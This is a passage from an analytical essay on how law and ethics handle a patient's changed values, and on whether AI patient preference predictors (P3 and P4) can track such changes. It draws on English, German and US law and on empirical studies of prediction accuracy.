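Poole ruled that words count as things done, and that the court may consider what a patient says or does after losing capacity. The inconsistency with the earlier decision has to be clear, but wavering may be enough to show that the decision is no longer fixed. He found the refusal invalid and authorised the transfusion. Mrs W's document said it would stay in force until she revoked it in writing, but this clause did not make the refusal binding, because English law does not let people make their directives irrevocable.

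Besides the afternoon's conversation, he relied on Mrs W's earlier conduct. In 2020 she had given her children power over most of her medical treatment, though she must have known they were hostile to her faith, and she had not told them about the directive. Earlier in 2021 she had insisted that a "do not resuscitate" notice be removed, without adding that she would refuse blood.

This evidence can be read in other ways. Mrs W had specifically withheld from her children the power to decide about life-sustaining treatment, and someone can want resuscitation and still refuse blood. The geriatrician also wrote that day that she had given a clear rationale for refusing blood and probably had capacity, though he later told the court that her second set of answers had been formulaic and her first more thoughtful. Poole acknowledged that the evidence did not all point one way. The case shows that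 a treatment decision can depend on which of a patient's conflicting statements a listener takes to be the real one.

Before this ruling, it was unclear whether conduct after the loss of capacity could count. Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, pointed out that withdrawing a directive and granting a power of attorney both require capacity, while the third ground does not mention it. She wanted the law clarified. Ruck Keene notes that a narrow reading, which counts only conduct before capacity was lost, would give doctors a simple rule. It could also oblige them to withhold treatment from someone begging for it. In the earlier case *Re QQ* (2016), another judge said in passing that a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment would not have invalidated her refusal.

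Poole (2025), in *Re AB*, kept to his broader reading, and none of the parties objected. AB was a 43-year-old man whose brain was deprived of oxygen a month after he apparently signed a living will. He sometimes smiled when his fiancée or family was with him, but Poole did not treat this as inconsistent with his refusal, because AB could no longer have any thoughts about it. The climber in situation D is much more like Mrs W. If the climber had signed a directive, her saying on most days that she does not want to die might well invalidate it.

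### Circumstances the patient did not foresee

Under section 25, even a valid directive is not applicable if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which the patient did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision. In AB's case, nobody showed the living will to his doctors for nearly four months, and he had been on life-sustaining treatment for over a year by the time of the ruling. Poole considered whether this was an unforeseen circumstance and concluded that the delay would only have strengthened AB's refusal.

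A refusal may also still apply when the patient becomes more seriously ill than she was when she made it. In a 2014 case that the Law Society summarises, a 63-year-old Jehovah's Witness refused blood while she had capacity, and the court applied her refusal to the more serious condition she developed afterwards. For the climber, a better prognosis than she expected might matter more than a worse one. If her directive assumed that burns would leave her unable to use her hands, but her surgeons expected most of their function to return, her doctors would have a reasonable argument that it did not apply.

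It would be harder to argue that her future adaptation is an unforeseen circumstance, because the test concerns circumstances that exist, and in situation B she has not yet adapted. Ruck Keene considers a similar argument that patients who have already lost capacity might never have signed if they had known how differently they would feel. He warns that this argument comes close to replacing the patient's autonomy with paternalism. He also argues that a refusal can be binding even if the person lacked information about the treatment's benefits. The philosophers' point that healthy people misjudge disability therefore has limited force in English law, unless doctors can identify a specific fact she overlooked.

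The wording of a directive can avoid some of these problems. Poole read AB's living will as refusing treatment for severe brain damage only if he was unlikely to live without full-time care and also unlikely to regain the ability to decide for himself. If the climber's directive had set the same conditions, her doctors would treat her in situation B, because they expect her to regain that ability.

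In situation C, even a signed directive would no longer bind her doctors, because she told her friends she had changed her mind while she still had capacity. She did not need to put this in writing. But her doctors might find the old document and never hear about the conversation. Poole advises doctors who receive a directive to ask family and friends whether anything casts doubt on it. Doctors may continue life-sustaining treatment while a court resolves the question.

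### Germany's test of fit and presumed will

German doctors and representatives have to check both the form of an advance directive and whether it still applies. According to *Advance Decisions* from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, a directive binds only if the wishes in it match the patient's current living and treatment situation. The patient can revoke it at any time and in any form. *Create a living will*, official guidance published by the town of Weil am Rhein, adds that even a directive that fits the situation may no longer bind if concrete evidence suggests that its terms should no longer apply. These rules are now in section 1827 of the Civil Code, according to the town of Gerlingen (2026).

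If there is no directive, or it does not fit the situation, the patient's representative must work out her presumed will and follow it. DRZE's *Living will* explains that the representative must use concrete indications, particularly the patient's earlier statements, her ethical or religious convictions and her other personal values. The emails would be central to this. In situation B they could lead more directly to a refusal than in England, where they are one consideration in a best-interests decision. But the representative would still have to ask whether remarks about permanent dependence fit a patient who may recover much of her independence.

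In situation C, the climber's conversation with her friends could revoke a signed directive. That conversation would also be the best evidence of her presumed will, because she no longer holds her earlier convictions.

### Standards of proof and revocation in the United States

US states may still require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes, a requirement that Ruck Keene thinks has lapsed in England. *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) concerned Nancy Cruzan, who was in a persistent vegetative state after a car crash. Her parents wanted her feeding tube removed. She had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally, but Missouri's highest court did not think this reliable enough. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution permits states to require clear and convincing evidence of an incompetent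 patient's wishes before life support ends, but it did not oblige them to do so.

The climber's emails are stronger evidence than Cruzan's conversation. But in situation B, a court applying Missouri's standard could still find them too general to determine whether a patient with a good chance of recovery should go without a ventilator.

State law also determines how someone revokes a directive. The 1993 version of the Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model state law revised in 2023, let people revoke an instruction in any way that communicated their intention to revoke it. The climber's change of mind in situation C could meet that test if she meant to cancel the document, not just tell her friends how she felt. States differ more over situation D. Texas allows a patient to revoke a directive whatever her mental state, whereas Florida requires her to be competent. The Texas rule explicitly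 gives patients like Mrs W what Poole had to infer from the word "done".

### Will and preferences under the disability convention

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Britain and Germany have ratified but the United States has only signed, requires respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences". In a 2014 general comment on legal capacity, the committee that monitors the convention said decision-makers should use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests if nobody can determine what a person wants, even after significant efforts.

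That phrase comes from the committee, not the treaty, and governments and scholars dispute how far it obliges states to abandon laws based on capacity. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, meaning her deeper and more lasting commitments, from the preferences she expresses at the moment, and notes that the two can conflict. In situation D, the phrase does not determine whether the climber's emails express her will and her resistance to dying expresses a preference, or whether her will changed with her injuries.

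It is easier to apply in situation C, where her later statements express both. In situation B, it would direct her doctors to the emails rather than to a general judgement about what is good for burns patients, but they would still have to interpret what she meant by dependence.

### The legal status of a prediction

A predictor's output could not itself be an advance decision in England. The Act defines an advance decision as one that a person makes while she has capacity, and a prediction is not her decision. In AB's case, where some relatives claimed that the living will was a forgery, Poole said that a document someone else wrote without the patient's knowledge is not her advance decision. If the climber had read a P4's summary of her wishes, corrected it and signed it before a witness, the document could be binding because she had adopted it as her decision, regardless of the software's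 accuracy.

A prediction also could not revoke a directive. In English law, revocation depends on something the patient has done, and in German law it depends on concrete evidence, so a 90% chance that the climber will come to value her new life would not cancel her signed refusal. A P4 could at most help with one part of the test for unforeseen circumstances. Once surgeons had identified a fact she overlooked, the P4 might offer evidence about whether knowing that fact would have changed her decision.

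A prediction is best used as evidence when there is no binding directive. An English decision-maker could use it to consider which values would be likely to influence the patient, and a German representative could use it to work out her presumed will. A P4 trained on the climber's own writing fits both tests better than a P3, whose data concern other people. But her representative can read the emails too, so the P4's output adds something only if it reveals a pattern that a careful reader would miss. It should not count as evidence independent of the emails.

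In *Law, Ethics, and the Patient Preference Predictor* (2014), Dresser thought that the P3 could fit into existing American law. But it was unclear to her whether courts would treat its results as evidence of what this patient would prefer, or of what a reasonable person with her characteristics would prefer. The difference matters most in a state with Missouri's standard. A finding that 80% of similar women would accept the grafts might help a surrogate who has nothing else to go on, but it is hard to see how it could be clear and convincing evidence of what the climber wants.

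No court seems to have ruled on a predictor's output yet. In both of the English cases he decided, Poole examined when the patient had spoken, what they could still understand and whether anyone had influenced what they said. A judge could put similar questions to a P4's developers, who would need to show which of the climber's statements had produced the result and whether those statements came from before or after the explosion.

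## How a predictor fails when values break

When an injury changes a patient's values, each type of predictor has a different problem. A P3 uses almost nothing the climber has said, so its prediction barely changes when she does. A model built on health records relies heavily on how she rated her life before the explosion, and a P4 relies on an archive she mostly wrote before it.

### Survey answers from people who were never injured

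The details a clinician would enter into a P3, such as the climber's age, education, religion and marital status, mostly stay the same after the explosion. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler's survey would also cover people's physical, psychological and social circumstances. But unless the survey includes questions specifically about serious injuries, the P3 will give the same probability for a given treatment in situation B, just after the explosion, as in situation C, two years later, when she has told her friends she was wrong.

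The P3 never had her emails, so it can't base its prediction on her old refusal. Its error comes instead from the survey answers. A representative sample would include very few survivors of major burns, so most answers about life after such burns would come from people imagining it. If healthy people tend to overestimate how bad a disability would be, the P3's predictions will reflect that overestimate, however large the sample.

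Asking respondents whether they have lived with a disability would only partly help. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) analysed a typical survey of this kind, in which 1,430 Swiss people aged 58 or over gave their preferences on three treatments. The survey was cross-sectional, meaning it compared different people at one time. A model could learn from such data that disabled respondents accept more treatment than others, but not whether they had always felt that way or had changed after becoming disabled. The climber's doctors need to know about that change.

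### Health records and earlier questionnaires

Hospitals already hold more personal data than a P3 would use. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of models trained to predict how patients would rate outcomes such as their own pain, mobility and satisfaction after a medical event. Nearly all of the models used demographic data. Models in 52 of the studies also used the patient's answers to similar questionnaires from before the event, and some added other illnesses, income or details of the surgery.

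Most of these models did moderately well at best. Researchers often score them by the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The studies' best reported scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.94, with a mean of 0.78.

When researchers checked which inputs mattered most, the answers from before the event ranked first or second. That makes sense for joint and spinal surgery, which most of the studies covered. Someone having a knee replaced wants to return to a life she already values, and she fills in a questionnaire beforehand because the operation is planned. The climber was burned when her stove exploded, so she filled in no questionnaire just beforehand. If her records contain an old one from a shoulder injury, it describes a strong woman with one bad joint, and a model that relies on it will be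 using the part of her record that the burns have made most out of date.

A model of this kind can learn about change if enough patients in its training data have gone through it. In some of the orthopaedic studies, poor scores before surgery predicted larger improvements after it. A model trained on burn patients' answers from before and after their injuries might learn how they usually adapt, but researchers have hardly any pre-injury answers.

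Such a model also predicts how a patient will rate her life, which is different from what she would choose. Balch and colleagues treat the two as nearly the same, reasoning that if we know how a patient would assess her life after an intervention, we can know whether she would prefer to have it. Dax Cowart is a counterexample. He rated his later life highly but still said he would want the freedom to refuse the treatment that made it possible.

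### What fine-tuning does to an archive

Developers have moved from the P3 towards more personal designs. *Patient preference predictors revisited* calls this a "race for Px" and identifies its assumption that more detailed data will bring predictions closer to what patients truly want. In the climber's case, most of the added detail would describe who she was before the explosion.

As Marchegiani (2026) explains in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a language model predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of one, and fine-tuning shifts these predictions. If the climber often wrote that being dependent would be unbearable, a model fine-tuned on her emails becomes more likely to finish a sentence about dependence that way.

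In Marchegiani's account, this training removes the context of each statement, including the date, the listener and whether the writer was joking. A remark from fifteen years ago then counts as much as one from last week. Developers could avoid some of this by keeping the date on each email. But the model would still have to learn from a few recent emails that the patient's views had changed, and whoever used it would have to ask about the right period.

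The P4's designers suggest repeating medically relevant text in training and favouring medical records and private messages over social media. Marchegiani objects that the source of a statement is a poor guide to its relevance. These rules could even make things worse in situation C. The climber's old emails about her injured partner are private and concern a serious injury, so developers would probably repeat them. She later changed her mind, but she said so in conversation with friends, so the archive may not include it. Because her hands are badly burned, she may also write much less than she used to.

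Some data from after the injury would be misleading too. The climber stops buying ropes because she cannot use them, which doesn't show that she has stopped caring about climbing. Nurses' notes from the first months may record her saying "no more" at dressing changes, when she meant only the dressing change. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* makes the general point that records, past choices and digital traces reflect past contexts and may miss changing values. It also cites a warning from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care, that digital traces do not automatically count as an expressed wish and may conflict with the evolving meaning of earlier statements.

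Her words may also have changed meaning. A model trained on fifteen years of her emails has learned what she used to mean by "independent". If she now writes "I have to stay independent", the model might treat this as a reason to refuse treatment, although she now means that she decides when her carer comes.

In situation B, the archive contains nothing about what living with burns is like for the climber. The P4 would still produce an answer, and Marchegiani argues that it would fill the gap with patterns from the general text developers first trained the model on. That text may well include survivors' memoirs, so the answer could be more hopeful than her emails. But even if it sounded like her, it would be a prediction from what other people wrote, as in a P3. Her sister might be unable to tell which parts came from the climber.

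### Forty old statements and six new ones

A predictor can miss a change of mind when most of its material predates the change. Suppose that in situation C, the climber's archive contains 40 relevant statements from before the injury and 6 from after it, and that 4 of the earlier statements and 5 of the later ones favour treatment. A predictor that counted them all equally would put her support for treatment at 9 out of 46, or about 20%. The later statements alone give 5 out of 6, or about 83%.

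Developers could give each later statement the weight of *k* earlier ones. The estimate is then (4 + 5*k*) / (40 + 6*k*).

| Weight of each later statement (*k*) | Estimated support for treatment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 20 | 65% |
| Later statements only | 83% |

To reach 50%, the predictor would have to count each later statement eight times as much as an earlier one. If a typical later statement is nine years newer than a typical earlier one, a statement's weight would have to halve every three years. That rule would be drastic for most patients, because it would also discount a religious belief that someone had held for decades and stopped mentioning.

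The required weight also rises with the number of earlier statements. If the archive held 400 of them with the same proportion in favour, each later statement would have to count 80 times as much as an earlier one to bring the estimate to 50%. So adding more of her old emails, which developers would normally expect to improve a P4, makes her change of mind harder to detect.

A fine-tuned language model does not literally count statements as votes, and a person's statements should not all carry equal weight. Forty emails may repeat a single opinion that the climber formed at 22, and her six later remarks might all come from one good afternoon. Even if the remarks were independent, six is a small sample, and a standard 95% interval around 83% runs from roughly 44% to 97%. One clear sentence, such as "I used to think I'd rather die, and I was wrong", should outweigh all forty emails because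 it refers to the old view and rejects it, but a predictor that only averages the statements would give it no extra weight.

Weighting by recency helps in situation C because the climber has said something since the injury. In situation B, the patient has been sedated since the explosion, so there are no later statements for *k* to multiply. The estimate is 4 out of 40, or 10%, whatever weight the developers choose. They could give more weight to the most recent of the forty, but she made those statements before she had ever been badly burned.

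Favouring the newest statements can also mislead when they come too early in recovery. If the infection had struck three months after the explosion instead of two years, her latest remarks might have been mainly about painful dressing changes. A rule that favoured them would treat her reaction to that pain as her settled view of life with burns. In situation D, no formula can determine how much the later statements she made without capacity should count, because that depends on the moral dispute over whether such wishes have authority.

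Developers could also leave the model as it is and put her later statements into the prompt. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes an experimental agent that works similarly. Participants considered five scenarios involving cardiopulmonary resuscitation, including being confined to bed after chemotherapy. The researchers added the answers from each round to later prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent then recommended for or against resuscitation and gave reasons. The researchers chose this method because fine-tuning would have been too slow for a live exchange.

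A few examples in a prompt may not change a model's answers much, though. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) showed language models 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients and asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted 82% of the others in one version of the task and 76% in another, so the examples did contain useful information. Newer language models may do better. The climber's case may also be easier, because a model can read "I was wrong" directly, whereas in the kidney task it had to infer priorities from choices.

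### What the prototypes have tested

The ethicists Starke and Jox, who had been sceptical about the P4, built the first working predictor of this kind with their colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) compares several machine-learning techniques using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. Earp and colleagues report a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. They call the predictor "P4-like", but it learned from survey data rather than anyone's emails or diaries, so it is closer to a P3 with better statistics.

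The predictor's developers consider its 70.6% accuracy as good as or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. For a rough comparison, *I Wish I Knew* used data from the Swiss part of the same survey to test how well 667 people over 50 knew their partners' end-of-life wishes. On average, they got 1.9 out of 3 treatment preferences right, or about 63%, and 5.1 out of 11 preferences overall. The partners and the software weren't tested on identical questions, so the gap between 63% and 70.6% may not mean much.

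The National University of Singapore, where Earp and Julian Savulescu work, is developing a P4. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, users work through structured dilemmas, from which the system learns how they weigh things such as a longer life, comfort, independence and the burden on others.

NUS Medicine says its P4 does not treat preferences as fixed, meaning that it allows for people's priorities to differ between situations. The climber might put comfort first if she were dying and independence first if she were likely to recover. Allowing for this is valuable, but priorities can differ in this way even for someone whose values never change. Neither group appears to have tested whether its predictions remain accurate after a person's values change, which would require questioning the same people again after an illness or injury. The Swiss model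 would also have to extrapolate to the climber, who is much younger than the people in its training data.

Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by a study in which scientists at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each. The scientists then had language models use the transcripts to answer a long social survey as each person would. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

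This is a lower standard than getting 85% of answers right. If people repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks, the models would have matched about 68%. Marchegiani also points out that the models had the interview transcripts in their prompts, so their success is not good evidence for fine-tuning on years of emails. The two-week comparison also treats every changed answer as a limit on what anyone could predict, whether the person misread the question or changed her mind.

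### Changes within two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked the same people to imagine that one kidney was available and to choose which of two patients should get it. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged to make them harder to recognise.

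On average, people changed their answers to these repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time. They did so more often when the choice was difficult, and somewhat more often when they took longer to decide.

To test whether people's underlying priorities had also changed, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then gave pairs of these models 10,000 random choices and measured how often they agreed, correcting for chance. If two models agreed on 85% of choices and chance alone would produce 50% agreement, the corrected score would be (85 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.7. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

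That decline is the study's best evidence that noise alone doesn't explain the results. Careless answers would also make two models disagree, but the disagreement should be about as large after two days as after ten. Disagreement that grows with time suggests that people's priorities were changing, or at least that they were approaching the task differently.

The researchers grouped people by whether their answers to the repeated choices were stable and whether their fitted models were stable. For 55 people, the answers changed but the models changed little. These people seem to have had fairly settled priorities and found the choices difficult, so their changed answers look more like noise. Another 153 were unstable in both ways and kept changing how much weight they gave to different facts about the patients. They might have been revising their views, treating each case separately or answering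 partly at random.

The other 196 people gave stable answers and tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They might have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their last answers the best, or they might have become tired and taken shortcuts, which would make their first answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers often need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell which explanation is right.

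Predictors were least accurate for the 153 unstable people. One kind of personalised model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for them than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. When the researchers trained that model on a single session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group increased over time for three of the four sessions used for training.

These people were deciding about strangers' kidneys, not their own treatment, and as far as anyone knows, nothing dramatic happened to them during the study. The study therefore measures ordinary drift over a few days, not a break in values. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote it, also defends the P4 and discloses that he founded and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

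The method would be useful in situation C if the climber had left enough material. A developer could fit one model to her statements from before the injury and another to those from after it, then compare their predictions. But the researchers had 60 answers to structured questions from each session, whereas the climber has left six remarks. A model fitted to six remarks could differ from the old one by chance, even if her values had not changed.

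### Whether surrogates' mistakes answer the objection

Bishop, as Earp and colleagues summarise him, objects that a P4 projects static data forward in a straight line and cannot allow for change through spiritual insight, existential revelation or the influence of a family's love. Herington and Kluger object that patients are often poor at predicting their own future preferences, and that what they say outside structured advance care planning tends to be unreliable.

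Bishop's objection fits the Jehovah's Witness who turned to Islam. A P4 trained on years of her writing as a Witness would probably have predicted that she would refuse blood, even after she gave up the belief behind the refusal. But the claim that a P4 cannot foresee transformation is too strong. A language model is trained on accounts of people who lost their faith or came to accept their injuries, and it can easily describe how the climber might do the same. It has no obvious way to predict whether she will, and nobody has yet shown that any predictor can.

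Herington and Kluger's objection is more fundamental, because better software would not resolve it. If the climber's emails wrongly predict how she would feel, even a perfect P4 will reproduce the mistake. The P4 also relies heavily on the kind of casual remark that Herington and Kluger consider least reliable.

Earp and colleagues answer both objections by comparing the P4 with human surrogates, who, they argue, also rely on static memories of old conversations and often guess wrong. A P4 could take in far more material than a relative can remember, including messages from the last few weeks, when a surrogate may have been out of touch. Families and doctors could also help refine its predictions. They add that people's memories change each time they reconstruct them, whereas a trained model stays the same, though they concede that consistency is not the same as truth. In reply to Herington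 and Kluger, they say that dismissing preferences because people mispredict themselves could mean disregarding advance directives too, which they consider extreme.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly notes that neither humans nor machines can reliably predict the preferences of a future person. But it acknowledges that researchers have yet to show whether AI handles changing preferences better or worse than surrogates do.

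The comparison is a good answer to people who demand perfection from a P4 but accept much less from relatives. It does not answer the objection about a break in values, because a predictor can be more accurate than surrogates on average but less accurate for patients whose values have changed. Suppose 10 in every 100 patients have had such a break. If a P4 is right about 72 of the other 90 but only 2 of these 10, its overall accuracy is 74%. If surrogates are right about 61 of the 90 and 7 of the 10, theirs is 68%. Despite the P4's higher overall accuracy, for someone like the climber in situation C, asking her sister would be much safer.

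These figures are invented, but surrogates could be expected to do better in situation C because the sister has spent two years with the climber since the injury and may have heard the climber say she had been wrong. The sister's memory of the climber's values will keep updating if she pays attention. It may also shift to suit the sister's own wishes. A trained model won't shift in that way, but if it stays the same while the patient changes, it becomes consistently wrong. Adding recent messages would help only if the climber had written some and the model gave them enough weight.

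The reply about advance directives is also weaker than it seems. People can have reasons to respect a directive even if it rests on a poor forecast, but an email is only evidence, and it is less reliable if the writer was guessing about something she had never experienced. So the climber's doctors can give her emails less weight without having to disregard a directive that someone else carefully wrote and signed.

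The comparison works better in situation B. The sister has never known the climber as a burn survivor, so, like the P4, she cannot foresee a change in the climber's values. The P4 may even be the better record of what the climber used to think. But the two will often make the same mistake, because the sister remembers the same fifteen years of remarks that the developers used to train the P4. If both predict that the climber would refuse, their agreement may reassure her doctors, although neither prediction is based on evidence from after the explosion.

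## Which preferences to predict, and how accuracy could be checked

If the climber's sister and the P4 both predict that the climber would refuse treatment, they may both be right about the preferences she had when she wrote the emails, but that leaves open whether those are the preferences they should predict. Rid and Wendler proposed a tool that would predict the option a patient "would most likely prefer", but did not specify when she would prefer it or what she would know by then. Earp and colleagues are more specific, but they describe substituted judgment both as deciding as the patient would if she had capacity and as deciding based on what she valued when she was last autonomous. If an injury changes her values, these two descriptions may lead to different decisions.

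### Five possible targets

A developer could build a predictor to estimate any of the following:

1. *Last capable*: the preference the patient held when she last had capacity.
2. *Capacity today*: the choice she would make if her capacity returned this afternoon and her doctors explained her condition to her.
3. *After adapting*: the view she would hold once she had lived with the injury long enough to get used to it.
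4. *Deeper values*: the option that best fits her fundamental commitments, even if fear or exhaustion would lead her to choose another.
5. *Her own rule*: the way she would want others to handle a change in her values, such as "treat me for a year and then ask me again".

A predictor has to estimate all of these largely from past evidence, but that evidence can support predictions about other times, just as a forecaster uses yesterday's readings to predict tomorrow's weather. A developer can therefore use the climber's old emails to predict her later preferences as well as her old one.

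The table applies each target to the three situations in which she cannot decide for herself.

| Target | B: sedated since the explosion | C: recovered and changed her mind, then lost capacity again | D: brain-damaged but expressing wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last capable | Earlier values, so probably refusal | Later values, so probably treatment | Earlier values, so probably refusal |
| Capacity today | Probably refusal, unless the news about her hands changes her mind | Treatment, if she could expect to get over the infection | Unclear, because she would need capacity that the damage has taken away |
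| After adapting | Unknown, and nobody will find out unless doctors treat her | Treatment, because she has already adapted to the burns | Possibly contentment, though she may never be able to give a considered view |
| Deeper values | Depends on what she meant by independence | Treatment, if her later values count as the deeper ones | Depends partly on whether her attachment to her sister counts |
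| Her own rule | Unknown unless she stated one | Probably to follow her later view, since she called the earlier one wrong | Unknown unless she stated one |

The last-capable target gives opposite results in B and C because the climber last had capacity on different dates, although her archive might be almost the same in both. The target works well in C, where she had two years to form her later view. It works less well if the person's last competent moments were terrible. Cowart asked a farmer for a gun minutes after the explosion. If he had capacity then and had lost it for good that evening, that request would have been his last capable preference. A developer could count only settled preferences, but would then have to decide how long a preference must last to count as settled.

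It is hard to say what having capacity today would mean in D. If the climber's brain were restored for an afternoon, she might be judging life with damage she no longer had. If she kept the damage but could somehow reason about it, we would be imagining a patient who does not exist. Schwan (2024), in *Weighing Patient Preferences*, cites a 2007 paper by Broström, Johansson and Nielsen whose title calls such questions about what the patient would have decided a "fundamental problem" for substituted judgment.

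A developer who chose to predict the patient's view after adapting would also have to decide whether to predict their view of their life or of the treatment decision. In 1996 Cowart thought his life was good but still wished he had been free to refuse the treatment that saved it. Predicting his opinion of his life would have favoured treatment, while predicting his opinion of the decision would have favoured letting him choose. Gerrek reports two answers from Andrea Rubin that also fit different targets. She said that she would have refused treatment, which concerns what she would have wanted at the time, and that her father was right to consent, which is her view after adapting.

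Following the patient's own rule would avoid much of this, because she would have chosen the target herself. But the climber never stated a rule, and her emails about disfigurement are weak evidence of how she would want others to treat a later change of mind. A predictor would have to infer the rule from even less evidence than it has about the grafts. A rule can also go out of date. If she had written at thirty that nobody should believe any later claim that she had adapted, she could withdraw that instruction in C along with her refusal. Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about whether she could still withdraw it in D.

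### Actual choices or deeper values

In their reply to Schwan, Earp and colleagues chose to predict the patient's fundamental commitments rather than the choice she would actually make. They want to exclude weakness of will, temporary emotional states and irrational fears, but they expect that in most cases the patient's own choice would fit her values.

The example of a man with a morbid fear of needles is persuasive because the fear keeps him from something he wants, such as getting well. The climber, by contrast, defended her horror of disfigurement for fifteen years and published a blog post about it, and nothing suggests that she wished to be rid of it. By this standard it looks like a commitment, so in situation B a predictor with the deeper-values target would probably still predict refusal. Her doctors could not dismiss her view as a phobia merely because they expected it to fade.

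The answer is less helpful in C, because the climber has held two sets of commitments and the advice to follow her commitments could mean either. Earp and colleagues can reply that they mean those she held when she was last autonomous, which are the later ones. That settles the case, but it relies on the date of her last competent view, not on the distinction between a choice and the values behind it.

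A developer might instead look for a value that survived the injury. Cowart seems to have kept his love of physical activity, and the climber might always have cared about running her own life, first by climbing and later by directing her carer. But the more broadly someone describes a value, the more likely it is to survive and the less it helps anyone decide what to do. "Living on her own terms" fits both the refusal in her emails and her later wish to go on living. It can't support a recommendation unless someone specifies her terms, which changed after the injury.

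Knowing what a patient would choose may not settle what others should do. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* discusses Brudney's argument that this knowledge is close to decisive for some patients and carries little weight for others, depending on how authentic the choice would be. He also doubts that the meaning of a patient's past should always determine the meaning of her future. On his view, a surrogate could accept a P4's prediction as accurate and still have reason to give it little weight.

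### Adding up the values of different selves

Another approach is to count several sets of values instead of looking for a single correct one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how a person should decide when her values have changed or may change. He mentions that an experience she did not choose, such as the diagnosis of a chronic or terminal illness, can cause the change. In a later account of the book, he describes a person making such a choice as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values.

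His proposal adapts standard decision theory, in which a utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. To compare two options, a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Pettigrew keeps the person's current beliefs about the probabilities but replaces her current utilities with a weighted average across her selves. For an outcome *o*:

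*U*(*o*) = *w*(past) × *u*(past, *o*) + *w*(present) × *u*(present, *o*) + *w*(future) × *u*(future, *o*)

The weights *w* add up to 1. Pettigrew wrote this for people making their own decisions, so using it for a sedated patient extends his idea.

Suppose that in situation B the climber's earlier self values death at 0 and survival with severe burns at −40. If she survives, her later self will value her life at +60 if she adapts and −40 if she does not. Her doctors estimate a 70% chance that she adapts, so the expected value of survival for her later self is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (−40) = 30. If the earlier self gets a weight of *w* and the later self gets the rest, the value of treatment is −40*w* + 30(1 − *w*), or 30 − 70*w*. Treatment is better than death only if the earlier self gets less than about 43% of the weight.

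These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows where people might disagree. Her sister and her surgeon could agree on every utility and probability and still reach opposite conclusions because they gave the earlier self different weights. A P4 might help estimate how strongly the earlier self felt, and better follow-up studies of burn survivors might give a more reliable estimate of the chance of adapting, but neither would determine the weight *w*.

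Pettigrew devotes the second half of the book to how the weights should be set, and his opening examples show why no simple rule will work. For years Blandine wanted to play in a band, but she has lost all interest and must now choose between joining a friend's band and taking a physics degree. Giving her old ambition little weight is natural, and the climber's friends would treat her emails in C the same way. Fernando wants to sign a binding commitment to give part of his pension to charity, although he expects that when he retires he will prefer to give it to his children. If he signs, he decides now for his later self, much as the climber would if she signed a directive.

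Deborah's case shows a problem with relying on predicted gladness. She can conceive now, while she has a virus that would give her child a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, or wait three months and avoid the risk. If she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child so much that she would not swap it for any other, but this is a poor reason not to wait. A doctor who treats the climber because the climber will later be glad of it has to explain why her gladness should count for more than Deborah's. The doctor could answer that the climber would have learned what life with burns is like, whereas Deborah would mainly have formed a new attachment. That answer works only as far as learning explains the climber's change of mind.

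The sum also requires the two selves to use the same scale, and Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether utilities can be compared between selves at all. If the earlier self's −40 should have been −80 on the later self's scale, the sum would favor treatment only if the earlier self got less than about 27% of the weight. Response shift makes this a practical problem, because months of dressing changes may alter what a patient means by "a bad day".

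Pettigrew's rule also leaves open whose beliefs to use for a sedated patient, because it relies on the decision-maker's current beliefs and she has none in the relevant sense. Using her surgeons' prognosis would correct her old belief that burns would permanently end her independence, without changing her values. In D, the rule does not determine whether a patient who enjoys music and looks for her sister has utilities that should enter the sum.

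Developers could set how much weight the earlier and later selves get without noticing. If a predictor weighted all 46 statements in the climber's imagined archive equally, her earlier self would have about 87% of the influence on the result because she had longer to write.

### When the decision changes the preferences

The climber's later preferences depend partly on what her doctors do now. Nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forbidding anything, raise a similar problem. One test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge only because it led to an experience that changed their values, which would make their approval a product of the nudge.

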